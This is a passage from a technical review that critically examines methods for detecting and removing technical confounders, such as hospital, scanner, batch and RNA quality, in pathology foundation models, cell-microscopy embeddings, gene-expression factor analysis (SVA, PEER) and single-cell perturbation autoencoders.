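Developers have started to compete on robustness. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents a newer family of models as the most robust available, but the comparison is the developers' own and the paper reports no outside check of the ranking. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) sums up the independent studies and concludes that model features encode the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology, even though the models learned from large and diverse datasets.

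All these measurements use hospital labels, but only to evaluate finished models. They also share a weakness, because hospitals differ in more than equipment. Kömen and colleagues list patient demographics, along with staining and scanning, among the causes of hospital signatures. They chose slides of the same organ and disease to limit differences between patients, but the stage of disease still varied somewhat between sources, so a classifier that identifies the hospital may be relying partly on real biological differences.

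### How the signal affects predictions

Kömen and colleagues tested whether a classifier uses the hospital signal by varying how strongly hospital and tumour were associated in the training set. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half from each Dutch hospital and half showing tumour. In the balanced set, each hospital supplied half the tumour patches. In the most extreme set, all the tumour patches came from one hospital and all the normal patches from the other. The test set reversed this arrangement, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would get every test patch wrong, while one that relied only on the tissue would be unaffected.

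Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training to below 50% with the extreme set, and below 20% for some models. The extreme set is an unfair test in one respect, because hospital and tumour coincide perfectly in it and nothing in the training data indicates which of them the user cares about. The intermediate sets are more informative about practice. In one, 12,500 of the 15,000 patches from the first hospital showed tumour, compared with 2,500 of the 15,000 from the second. The correlation between hospital and tumour was therefore 0.67, slightly above the 0.6 in the invented archive, and accuracy was already clearly lower than with balanced training. Colour correction helped with the unbalanced sets but did not bring accuracy back to the balanced level.

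Newer models such as UNI and Virchow were more robust on the intermediate sets than an older model, Ciga, even though the hospital was easier to identify from their embeddings. How easily a probe can identify the hospital is therefore a poor guide to how much the hospital will distort a prediction.

Scanning the same tissue several times gives a more direct measurement. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six makes and models of scanner. They then trained classifiers on embeddings from five foundation models to predict a mutation in EGFR, a gene that matters in choosing treatment. For each specimen m they compared the classifier's raw scores across scanners:

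variation = average over m of [ standard deviation of the scores / |mean of the scores| ]

On 224 test specimens, this variation ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, depending on the foundation model. The tissue was the same every time, so the scanning must have caused the variation.

The measure exaggerates differences between scores near zero. Raw scores of 2.0 and 2.4 give a variation of 0.09, but scores of 0.1 and 0.5, which are equally far apart, give 0.67. Specimens about which the classifier is unsure, with a mean score near zero, can therefore dominate the average, and a model can lower its variation by giving more extreme scores. Even so, the measure revealed variation that a visual check missed. UNI's variation was 0.40, although the slides didn't appear to cluster by scanner in a two-dimensional map of its embeddings.

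### ICA on a cell-microscopy model

The studies above use labels to measure a technical signal and do not test ways to find it without them. Nelson and colleagues made the most complete attempt so far to separate factors in real images without labels. They applied whitening and ICA to OpenPhenom's embeddings, a method motivated by their theorem on the true factors.

Nelson and colleagues used images from RxRx3-core, a public library of cell-painting experiments. In these experiments, technicians perturb some of the cells on a plate, leave others untreated as controls, then stain and photograph them all. The perturbations here were CRISPR guides, which target a chosen gene. Because cells on the same plate share a staining run and many other conditions, the team treated each plate as a batch. They tested whether a classifier could tell perturbed cells from controls on plates it had not seen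 in training. A classifier that relied on the quirks of its training plates would do badly.

They proceeded as follows.

1. They took one patch from each of about 222,000 images, using only the first colour channel and the top left-hand corner, to keep the computation manageable.
2. They whitened OpenPhenom's embeddings of these patches, keeping all principal components, and estimated the ICA rotation. Neither step used a label.
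3. As a control, they also applied a random rotation to the whitened embeddings.
4. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on each version of the embeddings, with labels for "perturbed" and "control", and measured the AUROC on held-out plates.

The random rotation is an important control because any rotation preserves all the information in the whitened embeddings. If ICA did better than a random rotation, the reason would have to be its choice of axes. The type of classifier also matters. A decision tree splits the data by applying a threshold to a single coordinate, which works well if the useful information lies along one coordinate and badly if it is spread over many. An unrestricted linear classifier would have gained nothing from ICA because it can undo any rotation.

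The table shows the AUROC for each gene. Every comparison used the same 22,062 controls.

| Gene (number of guides) | Original embedding | Whitened | Whitened + ICA | Whitened + random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 (1) | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H (1) | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK (1) | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR (6) | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
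| PLK1 (6) | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC (1) | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA gave the best result for all six genes, beating the random rotation by 0.023 to 0.043. This is good evidence that its axes suit the task better than arbitrary ones. But whitening accounts for most of the improvement over the original embedding, from 56% for HCK to 74% for SRC. For MTOR, whitening added 0.027 and ICA a further 0.015.

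Whitening rotates the data to its principal components and rescales each coordinate. Rescaling hardly changes the splits that a decision tree can make, so nearly all of the benefit for a tree must come from the rotation. This rotation is apparently a good one, as it beats the random rotation for every gene except EIF3H.

The extra gain from ICA is small for some genes. It was 0.004 for PLK1, where the two figures compared each had a standard error of 0.002, and 0.012 for SRC, where the standard errors were 0.007 and 0.004. The consistency across genes is reassuring, but the six comparisons share their controls and so aren't independent. None of the classifiers is very accurate. Even with ICA, a randomly chosen MTOR image ranked below a randomly chosen control about 30% of the time.

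It is less clear how hard the test was, because the main text and the appendix describe it differently. The main text describes classifiers trained on 80% of the plates and tested on the remaining 20%. The appendix describes a separate classifier for each plate, tested on all the others, which is much harder because a classifier can learn little from one plate about how plates differ. Nelson and colleagues also seem to have estimated the whitening and the rotation on images from all plates, including the test plates. This gave the classifiers no labels, but it means the axes could be partly fitted to the test plates. A laboratory that received a new plate would have to estimate the axes again or use axes estimated without it.

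### Where the perturbation signal sits

Better transfer between plates does not by itself show that ICA separated biology from batch effects. Nelson and colleagues looked for further evidence in how the trees used the coordinates. If c lists the share of splits that used each of D coordinates, their sparsity score is

sparsity = ( √D − 1/‖c‖₂ ) / ( √D − 1 )

The score is 0 when the trees use all coordinates equally and 1 when they use only one. For MTOR, the score rose from 0.166 with the original embedding to 0.201 with whitening and 0.233 with ICA. For PLK1, it was about the same with whitening alone (0.307) as with ICA (0.305).

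As Nelson and colleagues point out, higher sparsity doesn't show that the coordinates the trees ignored held technical variation. They therefore ranked the coordinates by their importance for predicting the perturbation and compared the top k% with the rest:

concentration = AUROC(top k% of coordinates) / AUROC(remaining coordinates) − 1

| Version of the embedding | Top 25% | Top 33% | Top 50% |
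|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.163 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| Whitened | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.314 |
| Whitened + ICA | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.334 |
| Whitened + random rotation | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.235 |

With the original embedding, the top quarter of coordinates gave an AUROC 16.3% higher than the rest. After whitening and ICA, it was 38.6% higher (a concentration of 0.386), which would mean an AUROC of 0.69 for the top quarter if the rest were no better than guessing. Whitening again accounted for about three quarters of the rise. When the cut-off was the top half, ICA added only 0.02 to the concentration reached by whitening.

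Concentration shows that information about the perturbation gathered in fewer coordinates, but not where information about the plate went. The remaining coordinates might describe the plate, the cell cycle or noise, and the top quarter might describe the plate as well as the perturbation. One could test this by training a classifier to predict the plate, first from the top quarter and then from the rest. If ICA had separated plate from perturbation, the classifier should do badly on the top quarter. Nelson and colleagues had the plate records, which they used to hold plates out, but they report no such test. They also don't identify any latent as the effect of a particular microscope, stain or plate.

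There is a simpler explanation for the improvement than the separation of batch effects. Trees learn faster when a few coordinates carry the signal, so ICA could help them do better on new images from any plate. Testing on held-out images from the training plates would help decide between the explanations. If ICA helped as much there as on new plates, the gain would have little to do with batches.

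Nelson and colleagues conclude that their method disentangles batch effects from biological variation. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the label-free axes help a tree-based classifier transfer to other plates, with principal components contributing more of the gain than ICA. That result is useful to a laboratory that wants better predictions, but it doesn't show how much of a given prediction came from the plate.

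### EXPOSE and the search for scanner latents

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) matched latents to a named technical factor, but they used labels to find those latents. They tried to predict from small cores of prostate tissue whether patients who had had their prostates removed would relapse within five years. A microscope slide can hold many such cores, each appearing as a round spot.

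Two of the data sets contained the same 8,141 spots, scanned on scanner A (made by Aperio) for one and scanner B (made by 3DHistech) for the other. Four more data sets came from scanner A only. One showed cores from a different part of the prostate. The other three showed sections cut at 1 µm or 10 µm instead of the usual 2.5 µm, and sections left in the first stain for 40 minutes instead of four.

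The method has three steps, and labels enter at the second.

1. Witte and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from H0-mini, a pathology foundation model, using images from both scanners. It turned 768 coordinates into 3,840 latents without any labels.
2. They averaged the latents over each spot and trained a linear classifier to tell scanner A from scanner B, using scanner labels. They then ranked the latents by their weights in this classifier. A large positive weight meant that activity in the latent pointed to scanner B.
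3. They set the highest-ranked latents to zero and trained a linear classifier on the rest to predict relapse, using relapse labels and images from scanner A only.

The table gives the AUROC for relapse, multiplied by 100 and averaged over five runs.

| Test images | Original embedding | Autoencoder, none masked | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
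| Scanner B | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| Other part of prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| Thin sections | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| Thick sections | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| Long staining | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
| Average, known scanners | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| Average, unseen conditions | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

On the two known scanners, masking 256 latents improved on the original embedding by 1.18 points. The autoencoder with nothing masked accounted for 0.93 of those points, so removing scanner latents added 0.25. The standard deviations between runs were about as large as that addition (0.32 to 0.40).

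On the unseen conditions, masking 3,500 of the 3,840 latents gave the best result, an average gain of 0.75 points over the original embedding. Cores from another part of the prostate gained 2.36 points, although their preparation and scanner were standard. The three conditions with altered preparation gained an average of only 0.2 points. Thin sections scored lower than with the original embedding at every level of masking. The autoencoder alone lowered their score by 2.7 points, and masking 3,500 latents recovered less than one point. Witte and colleagues suggest that some shifts may involve factors that their scanner latents do not capture.

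Choosing how many latents to mask would also be difficult in practice. Masking 256 worked best on validation images from the known scanners, but it left the average for the unseen conditions 0.39 points below that of the original embedding. Choosing 3,500 required results from the unseen conditions themselves.

The gain at 3,500 masked latents probably does not come from removing scanner information. All four unseen conditions used scanner A, which also provided the relapse classifier's training images, so there was no change of scanner to correct for. The ranking also runs from the most positive weight to the most negative, so masking the top 3,500 should leave the 340 latents that most strongly indicate scanner A.

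Witte and colleagues' comparison of ranking methods adds to the doubt. They tried ranking latents by the absolute value of their weights, so that masking 3,500 left the 340 least related to either scanner. If scanner information were the problem, this should have worked best. It scored 68.81 on validation images from scanner A and 68.73 on images from scanner B, while the method they adopted scored 71.44 and 70.44. Some of those 340 latents may have done very little, which would partly explain the poor result.

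A simpler explanation is that a linear classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. For the other part of the prostate, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.76 to 0.11, which fits this explanation. Masking 3,500 latents at random and predicting relapse from the rest would have tested it, but Witte and colleagues report random masking only for a different measure.

That measure offers better evidence that the ranked latents carry scanner information. It resembles de Jong and colleagues' robustness index. It compares how often a spot's 20 nearest neighbours share its relapse label with how often they share its data set, after allowing for chance. The score rose steadily as Witte and colleagues masked latents in order of their scanner weight. Masking the same number at random changed it little until they had masked about 1,000. The latents most important for predicting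 relapse were also mostly different from those most important for identifying the scanner. Witte and colleagues describe the two kinds of information as partially separated, which seems fair.

However, the design avoids the hardest case, in which the scanner is correlated with the disease. Each scanner imaged every spot once, so scanner and relapse were unrelated in the pairs that trained the autoencoder. The relapse classifier then learned from only one scanner, so it could not have used the scanner as a shortcut. In the invented archive, where most slides from scanner A show a tumour, step 2 would also rank tumour latents highly, because they help distinguish the scanners. Masking them would remove part of the disease signal.

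### Using the confounder's record throughout

Liu and colleagues address that overlap directly by giving the network the values of both the target and the confounder during training. In *AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), they treat the latents of an autoencoder as a geometric space in which the target and the confounder each have a direction, t and c. They look for the direction closest to t among all those at right angles to c:

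p* = t − ( t·c / c·c ) c

An image's position along p* becomes its corrected score. In practice, instead of computing t and c first, the method adds a term to the autoencoder's training objective that raises the score's correlation with the target and lowers its correlation with the confounder. The term also encourages the encoder to arrange its latents so that both variables vary along straight lines. The method works for continuous confounders such as age, and for several confounders at once, provided there are more latents than confounders.

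Liu and colleagues keep the confounder in the representation, whereas many other methods try to remove it. They keep it because an autoencoder needs information such as the patient's age to reconstruct a brain image accurately. This lets them move along p* and decode a series of images that show what the corrected score responds to. They tested the method on three applications, with synthetic and real medical images, and report that it reduced the influence of confounders.

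The geometry also sets a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If the score is to have no correlation with the confounder, then

|correlation of score and target| ≤ √( 1 − r² )

where r is the correlation between target and confounder. In the invented archive r is 0.6, so the corrected score can correlate with tumour status at no more than 0.8, however good the network. De Jong and colleagues had argued in general terms that nobody is likely to remove a medical centre's influence afterwards without bias, because its directions probably overlap with those of real biology. The formula shows the size of the problem for one kind of correction.

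Let t be +1 for tumour and −1 for healthy, and let s be +1 for scanner A and −1 for scanner B. The best score uncorrelated with the scanner is 1.25t − 0.75s. A tumour slide scores 0.5 if it comes from scanner A and 2.0 if it comes from scanner B, while a healthy slide scores −2.0 from scanner A and −0.5 from scanner B. The average score is zero for both scanners, as intended, but the same tissue still gets a different score depending on the scanner.

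A score that is uncorrelated with a confounder suits Liu and colleagues, who want to know whether an association between images and a disease remains after they allow for the confounder. A hospital that wants the same diagnosis from either scanner instead needs a score that stays the same when someone rescans the slide.

Carloni and colleagues pursue this second goal by training a small network on top of a fixed foundation model, using scans of the same specimens from different scanners. The training makes embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners more similar, and embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner less similar. This requires a record of which specimen and scanner each image came from. The same network is also trained to predict the EGFR mutation from separate, labelled slides. The scanner part of the training used 54 specimens, and the test set contained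 224.

| Foundation model | AUROC without | AUROC with | Variation without | Variation with | Change in variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 | −69% |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 | −21% |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 | −54% |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 | −8% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 | −34% |

Variation across scanners fell for all five models, and prediction of the mutation improved slightly. For GigaPath, the reduction across scanners was small, and variation between two magnifications rose by 11%. Most of the reductions are still substantial, and they are easier to interpret than the gains of EXPOSE or of ICA on OpenPhenom because the tissue stayed the same throughout the test. The paired scans show directly which changes in an embedding come from the scanner, so nobody had to search for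 a scanner latent or assume that tumour and scanner are independent.

The benefit depends on how many scanners are used for training, and which ones. Training with three types reduced the variation across all six by 27%, and the improvement levelled off at five. The pair that appeared most often in the worst combinations was two similar Leica models, while the best combinations always included a Leica and a Hamamatsu.

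Laboratories that cannot rescan their slides can imitate technical variation by altering the images. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on for foundation models using strongly altered images, and report fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features. This method requires no record of the scanner, but whoever designs the alterations has to guess what the unrecorded variation looks like.

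## Studies of gene expression and single cells

Laboratories measure gene expression by counting the RNA that cells make from each gene. A typical study produces a table with a few dozen to a few hundred samples and more than 10,000 genes, and a change of chemistry kit or a badly stored sample can shift the measurements of thousands of genes at once. Biologists were estimating such influences from the table alone well before anyone tried the same with neural network embeddings. Their two best-known tools, surrogate variable analysis (SVA) and PEER (probabilistic estimation of expression residuals), are linear and fairly simple. Many studies also kept good records of their samples, which researchers can use to check what the estimated factors contain.

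### How surrogate variable analysis and PEER work

Both methods treat the expression of gene i as a sum:

expression of gene i = bᵢt + Σₖ wᵢₖhₖ + noise

Here t is the variable of interest, such as a treatment, and bᵢ is its effect on gene i. Each hₖ is a hidden factor with one value per sample, and wᵢₖ is the strength of its effect on gene i. If the hidden factors were known, an ordinary regression could estimate bᵢ. The methods estimate these factors using the fact that a factor like RNA quality affects many genes in the same samples.

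SVA, in its usual form, does this in five steps:

1. Regress every gene on t and keep the residuals, the part of expression that t does not explain.
2. Find the principal components of the residuals. Shuffle the residuals of each gene across samples, and keep only the components that explain more variance than components of the shuffled data do.
3. Estimate for each gene the probability that the hidden factors affect it and the treatment does not, and use this as the gene's weight.
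4. Compute principal components again, this time from the original expression data with the weights applied. These are the surrogate variables.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times with the new surrogate variables.

SVA can deal with confounding because it returns to the original data in step 4. Suppose treatment t and batch b both have unit variance and a correlation of 0.6, and the expression of some gene is t + 2b. We can write b = 0.6t + e, where e is the part of the batch effect that is uncorrelated with treatment, so the gene's expression is 2.2t + 2e. A regression on t alone gives a treatment effect of 2.2, when the true effect is 1. The residuals from step 1 contain only e, and adding e to the regression reduces the noise but leaves the estimate at 2.2. Only a regression on both t and b gives the correct effect, so a useful surrogate variable must be free to correlate with the treatment.

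PEER fits a similar sum by Bayesian factor analysis. It alternates between estimating the factors from the gene weights and the weights from the factors, and its prior shrinks the weights of factors that add little to the fit. The user sets the maximum number of factors. GTEx, a large survey of gene expression in human tissues, uses 15 factors for up to 150 samples, rising to 60 for more than 350 (García-Nieto, Wang and Fraser, 2022, *Transcriptome diversity is a systematic source of variation in RNA-sequencing data*).

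Researchers then add the estimated factors to their final regression as covariates, next to the treatment and anything they recorded:

expression = β₀ + βₜ · treatment + β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ + noise

Neither method needs labels for the confounder, but SVA does need the values of the variable of interest. Analysts call supplying these values "protecting" the variable. Without them, step 1 has nothing to remove and SVA becomes close to ordinary principal component analysis.

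Geneticists add PEER factors to their models when they search for DNA variants that affect gene expression, because this helps them detect more variants. The practice is less risky in these searches than in a study of treatments. A person's DNA is seldom related to the day a laboratory sequenced the sample, so the factors mostly remove noise.

### What the estimated factors contained

Liu, Calton and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic analyses of human fetal retinal pigment epithelium gene expression*, studied a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells. They grew 23 lines of these cells in two media, one with glucose and one with galactose. Galactose forces the cells to produce energy differently. They sequenced both samples from each line together so that batch would not be associated with the medium.

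SVA found seven surrogate variables across the two media. One had a correlation of 0.91 with the medium, so it largely captured the treatment. The strongest correlation with RNA quality was 0.71, and the strongest with sequencing batch was −0.56. No surrogate variable tracked the donor's sex (strongest correlation −0.18) or ancestry (−0.34). Liu and colleagues suggest that the medium, RNA quality and batch affect expression broadly, whereas sex and ancestry affect only a small set of genes.

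The failure to detect sex as a factor suggests a general limitation. A hidden factor that changes 50 genes out of 15,000 adds too little variance to form its own component, but it could completely confound a study of those genes.

Even with the medium protected, the same surrogate variable still had a correlation of −0.62 with it, probably because the change of medium affected so many genes that step 3 could not find enough unaffected ones. A batch effect is an unlikely explanation because the design was paired. Liu and colleagues decided that including the surrogate variables would bias their estimates of the medium's effect, so they corrected only for recorded sex, ancestry, RNA quality and batch.

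SVA worked better when run on one medium at a time, which held the treatment constant. In the glucose samples, one surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.81 with RNA quality, and another had a correlation of 0.78 with batch.

The factors found in brain tissue were harder to interpret. In *Agonal Factors Distort Gene-Expression Patterns in Human Postmortem Brains*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 262 brain samples from donors whose last days were well documented, with records of fever, infection, surgery, unconsciousness, difficulty breathing and artificial ventilation. Ten of 16 surrogate variables and 10 of 15 PEER factors were significantly correlated with at least one of these conditions.

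Several surrogate variables correlated with more than three conditions. One rose with surgery and fell with infection, while another fell with fever, infection and difficulty breathing. In the terms used for latents, these variables have low modularity. Removing one would remove variation associated with several conditions, and it couldn't be used to measure how much fever alone contributed. The conditions are mixed partly because donors with a fever were also more likely to have had an infection.

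Before correction, 344 genes were associated with fever and 51 with infection. No gene was associated with either after Dai and colleagues removed the 10 surrogate variables that matched the records, or after they removed the 10 PEER factors instead. They conclude that researchers who lack such records can still correct for the circumstances of death. But they used the records to choose which factors to remove, which researchers without records could not do.

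In flies, PEER factors tracked a property of the whole sample. García-Nieto, Wang and Fraser measured transcriptome diversity, which describes how evenly a sample's RNA is spread over its genes:

diversity = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ G

where pᵢ is the share of RNA that comes from gene i and G is the number of expressed genes. Diversity is 0 if all the RNA comes from one gene and 1 if every gene contributes equally. With four genes that contribute 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, it is 1.75/2 = 0.875.

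In 851 fly samples, 28 of 60 PEER factors were significantly correlated with diversity, and these were generally the factors that explained the most variance. With so many samples, however, even a correlation of 0.07 is significant in a single test, so significance alone doesn't show that diversity explains most of what PEER finds. A better measure is how much explanatory power the factors lose when diversity is regressed out of them, which was 9.2% in flies, 6.8% in human blood and 6.3% in human muscle. García-Nieto and colleagues found no other recorded variable that accounted for as much across human tissues, so most of what PEER captures remains unexplained.

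It is also unclear whether diversity is an artefact. It varied with the chemistry kit, RNA quality and the software that processed the raw reads. But it also differed between male and female flies, and it fell in mouse livers treated with an inflammatory protein. Diversity varied widely among human brain samples, which García-Nieto and colleagues suggest may reflect different mixtures of cell types. Removing a PEER factor that tracks diversity could remove any of these technical or biological effects.

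Plain principal components pick up much of the same variation. In the fly data, diversity had a correlation of −0.47 with the second component. In 28 of 49 human tissues, the first component was the most closely related to diversity, with a median absolute correlation of 0.56. These results show that finding this source of variation doesn't require a more elaborate method, though they don't measure whether PEER corrects better than principal components.

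The first component in flies mainly separated males from females. Sex affects many genes in flies, so it dominated the data, although SVA could not detect it in the retinal cells. Removing the first component as technical noise would have removed the effect of sex. This risk is the main argument for methods that let the user protect a variable.

### Removing a factor or keeping it

When a factor correlates with the treatment, the researcher must decide whether to include it in the regression. If the factor is a batch effect, leaving it out mixes the effect of the batch into the estimated treatment effect. If it is part of the treatment's own effect, including it removes the biology that the researcher wants to find. In the extreme case, the treatment changes a gene only by switching on a metabolic programme, and the factor measures that programme exactly. A regression that includes the factor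 will then estimate the treatment effect as zero, although the treatment caused the whole change. The expression data look much the same in both situations. Statisticians also dispute whether an estimated factor can substitute for an unrecorded confounder.

Including the factor has a further cost even when it really is a confounder. If its correlation with the treatment is r, the standard error of the treatment effect grows by a factor of

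1 / √(1 − r²)

compared with an uncorrelated covariate that removes the same amount of noise. This is 1.27 for the correlation of −0.62 in the retinal cells and 2.4 for the correlation of 0.91.

Balliu, Durrant and colleagues (2019) faced this choice in their study of ageing, *Genetic regulation of gene expression and splicing during a 10-year period*. They sequenced RNA from the blood of 65 Swedish people at 70 and again at 80. They protected age, let the surrogate variables correlate with it, and included 15 of these variables in the regression along with two measures of the RNA sample. They accepted that this could hide some real changes, because they considered it necessary to avoid false ones.

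Among the 1,291 genes that Balliu and colleagues linked to age, age explained 7.9% of the variance on average before correction and 1.5% after. Most of the drop may be due to artefacts, such as the lower RNA quality of the samples taken at 80. But they also count the mixture of cell types in the blood as background noise, and someone who studies the ageing immune system might regard a change in that mixture as part of ageing.

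No correction can remove some confounders in such a design. The team processed both of a person's samples together, so the blood taken at 70 had spent about ten more years in storage than the later sample. Storage time and age are therefore perfectly confounded in these data. Comparison with other studies is more useful here. Of the 1,291 genes, 76% and 51% also changed with age in two groups where researchers had compared people of different ages. However, only 65% of the 49 genes that ranked among the top 1,000 in all three studies changed in the same direction in each.

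Dai and colleagues applied SVA to older disease studies that lacked records of how the donors died. They removed only surrogate variables that did not correlate significantly with the diagnosis, and added a bowel disease for comparison. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Disease | Genes before | Variables removed | Genes after | Genes lost | Genes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
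| Schizophrenia | 2,044 | 28 | 474 | 1,628 | 58 |
| Autism | 2,470 | 2 | 1,934 | 958 | 422 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 9,165 | 1 | 7,639 | 1,539 | 13 |

In schizophrenia, 80% of the genes found earlier dropped out of the results. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a sign that circumstances of death had confounded the earlier results. In support, they report that the genes that dropped out were enriched for responses to low oxygen in the two brain disorders but not in the bowel disease.

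The overlap with the lost schizophrenia genes is weaker evidence. Only 63 of those 1,628 genes (3.9%) were among the 344 fever genes. Fever genes made up 3.8% of all the genes in the brain data, so the overlap is about what we would expect by chance. The comparison is rough, though, because the older studies used a different technology and may have measured different genes.

The size of the loss is also surprising because the variables were supposedly unrelated to the diagnosis. As the example with e showed, including a covariate that is uncorrelated with the variable of interest reduces noise without changing the estimate. But if all 28 variables entered one model, and they were uncorrelated with each other but each had a correlation of just 0.1 with the diagnosis, together they would account for 28% of the variation in diagnosis. The correction could then have removed real differences between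 patients and healthy people. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that SVA and PEER may create false negatives and false positives.

### What neural models of single cells are told

Newer experiments measure gene expression in individual cells. In a pooled perturbation screen, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn genes up or down in a large population of cells, usually one gene per cell, and a barcode identifies the gene targeted in each cell. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after the change. Most neural models for these data are variational autoencoders that divide the latent variables into groups, and they differ mainly in which records determine what belongs in each group.

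scMEDAL, an autoencoder for single-cell data, uses the simplest record, each cell's batch label, to train two networks. One produces a representation without batch information, and the other describes how batches differ. This is useful for visualising a known batch effect, but it can't discover an unrecorded one.

*CRADLE-VAE* uses labels for artefacts instead. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CRADLE-VAE*, computed these labels from the expression data with six standard checks of quality. A cell fails if, for example, it has unusually few RNA molecules, if too much of its RNA comes from mitochondria (often a sign of a broken cell), or if software identifies it as two cells stuck together. Laboratories normally discard such cells. Baek and colleagues keep them and give each cell three groups of latents:

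- a basal state, for variation unrelated to the perturbation
- a perturbation effect, which depends on the recorded perturbation
- an artefact effect, equal to a·u, where a is 1 for a cell that failed the checks and 0 for one that passed

An additional training term is based on how a good cell would have looked with an artefact. The encoder receives a cell that passed quality control, along with the false information that it failed, and computes a basal state. Training pulls this state towards the one the encoder computes from typical failed cells with the same perturbation. To predict a clean cell, the user sets a to 0. Baek and colleagues report better predictions of perturbation effects than earlier models on four data sets, and more generated cells that pass quality control.

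No one has to annotate the cells, so in practice the method needs little more than a perturbation record. However, the checks rely on expert knowledge of what a bad cell looks like, and the model will miss any artefact they do not cover. All failed cells share the same vector u, so the model does not distinguish a broken cell from a doublet. Artefacts may also be confounded with the perturbation's effect, because switching off an essential gene can kill a cell, and a dying cell may fail the checks. The artefact latents could then absorb part of that effect.

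Two models from 2026 rely mainly on the record of perturbations. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that a perturbation changes only a small part of a cell's expression, so a model trained to reconstruct expression can do well while ignoring that part. They fitted a linear probe to predict the perturbation from the embeddings of each of three foundation models trained on large collections of cells. The probe did worse on all three than on principal components of the expression data.

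Their own model, PerturbedVAE, has one block of latents for what the perturbation changes and another for what it leaves alone. During training, each perturbed cell is compared with an unperturbed control cell, and the model pays a penalty if their invariant latents differ:

penalty = ‖ z_inv(perturbed cell) − z_inv(control cell) ‖²

*DRIFT* (disentangled responsive-invariant flow transport) has the same two blocks but uses more recorded information. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2026) tie each block to observed variables, citing the impossibility results for unsupervised disentanglement. The prior for the invariant block depends on the cell line, batch and sequencing depth, and the prior for the responsive block depends on the perturbation. To keep information about the perturbation out of the invariant block, a small network is trained to predict the perturbation from that block, and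 the encoder is penalized when the prediction succeeds. To predict a response, DRIFT copies the invariant block of a control cell and changes only the responsive one, so the predicted cell keeps the technical properties of the original. Bounoua and colleagues report better predictions than the strongest published method on every data set they tried.

Their model assumes that the perturbation is independent of the cell line and batch. A pooled screen makes this plausible because cells with different perturbations are grown in the same dish and sequenced together, much as a well-randomised cell-microscopy screen spreads treatments over plates. The assumption fails if the batch is a confounder. Suppose 80% of the cells with one perturbation are in batch 1 and 80% of those with another are in batch 2. If the two perturbations have equal numbers of cells, a latent that records the batch contains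 0.28 bits of information about the perturbation. DRIFT's penalty would push this information out of the block meant to hold it.

### Block identifiability

Knowing which perturbation each cell received helps separate the factors for the same reason that the auxiliary variables of Khemakhem and colleagues do. The latent variables have to fit the cells under each perturbation separately, which rules out many mixtures of factors that would fit the pooled data.

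For example, a responsive latent v and an invariant latent w might both average 0 in control cells, and one perturbation might raise the average of v to 2. If a model returned the mixtures (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, the perturbation would raise the average of each by 1.41. Neither mixture is invariant, so anyone who can group the cells by perturbation will see that the model has failed to separate the responsive and invariant blocks.

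This comparison alone does not purify the responsive latent. The mixture v + w also rises by 2, exactly as v does, even though it contains all of w. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues therefore has four main conditions, in a model where the latents affect one another linearly and have Gaussian noise:

1. The function that turns latents into expression is smooth and invertible.
2. For d responsive latents, there are at least 2d perturbations besides the control condition, and they change the means and variances of the latents in sufficiently different ways.
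3. The penalty on the invariant latents reaches its minimum, so that these latents are identical with and without the perturbation.
4. For each responsive latent, some perturbation cuts it off from the other latents that normally influence it.

Under these conditions, the model recovers each responsive latent up to order, scale and a constant. For the invariant latents the guarantee is weaker:

true invariant latents = A · (estimated invariant latents) + constant

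where A can be any invertible matrix. Researchers call this block identifiability. It guarantees that the block as a whole contains the right information, but the latents inside it may be mixed in any way.

This restriction matters when looking for a confounder, because technical variation that does not depend on the perturbation belongs in the invariant block, along with the cell's type and its stage in the cell cycle. If the block contains cell-cycle stage c and batch b, the model may return c + b and c − b. A biologist who only wants the effect of the perturbation can ignore the whole block, but one who wants to know how much the batch contributed to a prediction can measure only the block's total contribution, unless further information separates c from b.

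In simulations, the penalty raised the R² for recovery of the invariant block from 0.66 to 0.97. The correlation between individual estimated responsive latents and the true ones rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Jiang and colleagues generated these data from the model in their theorem, so the result confirms that training can find the solution when the assumptions hold.

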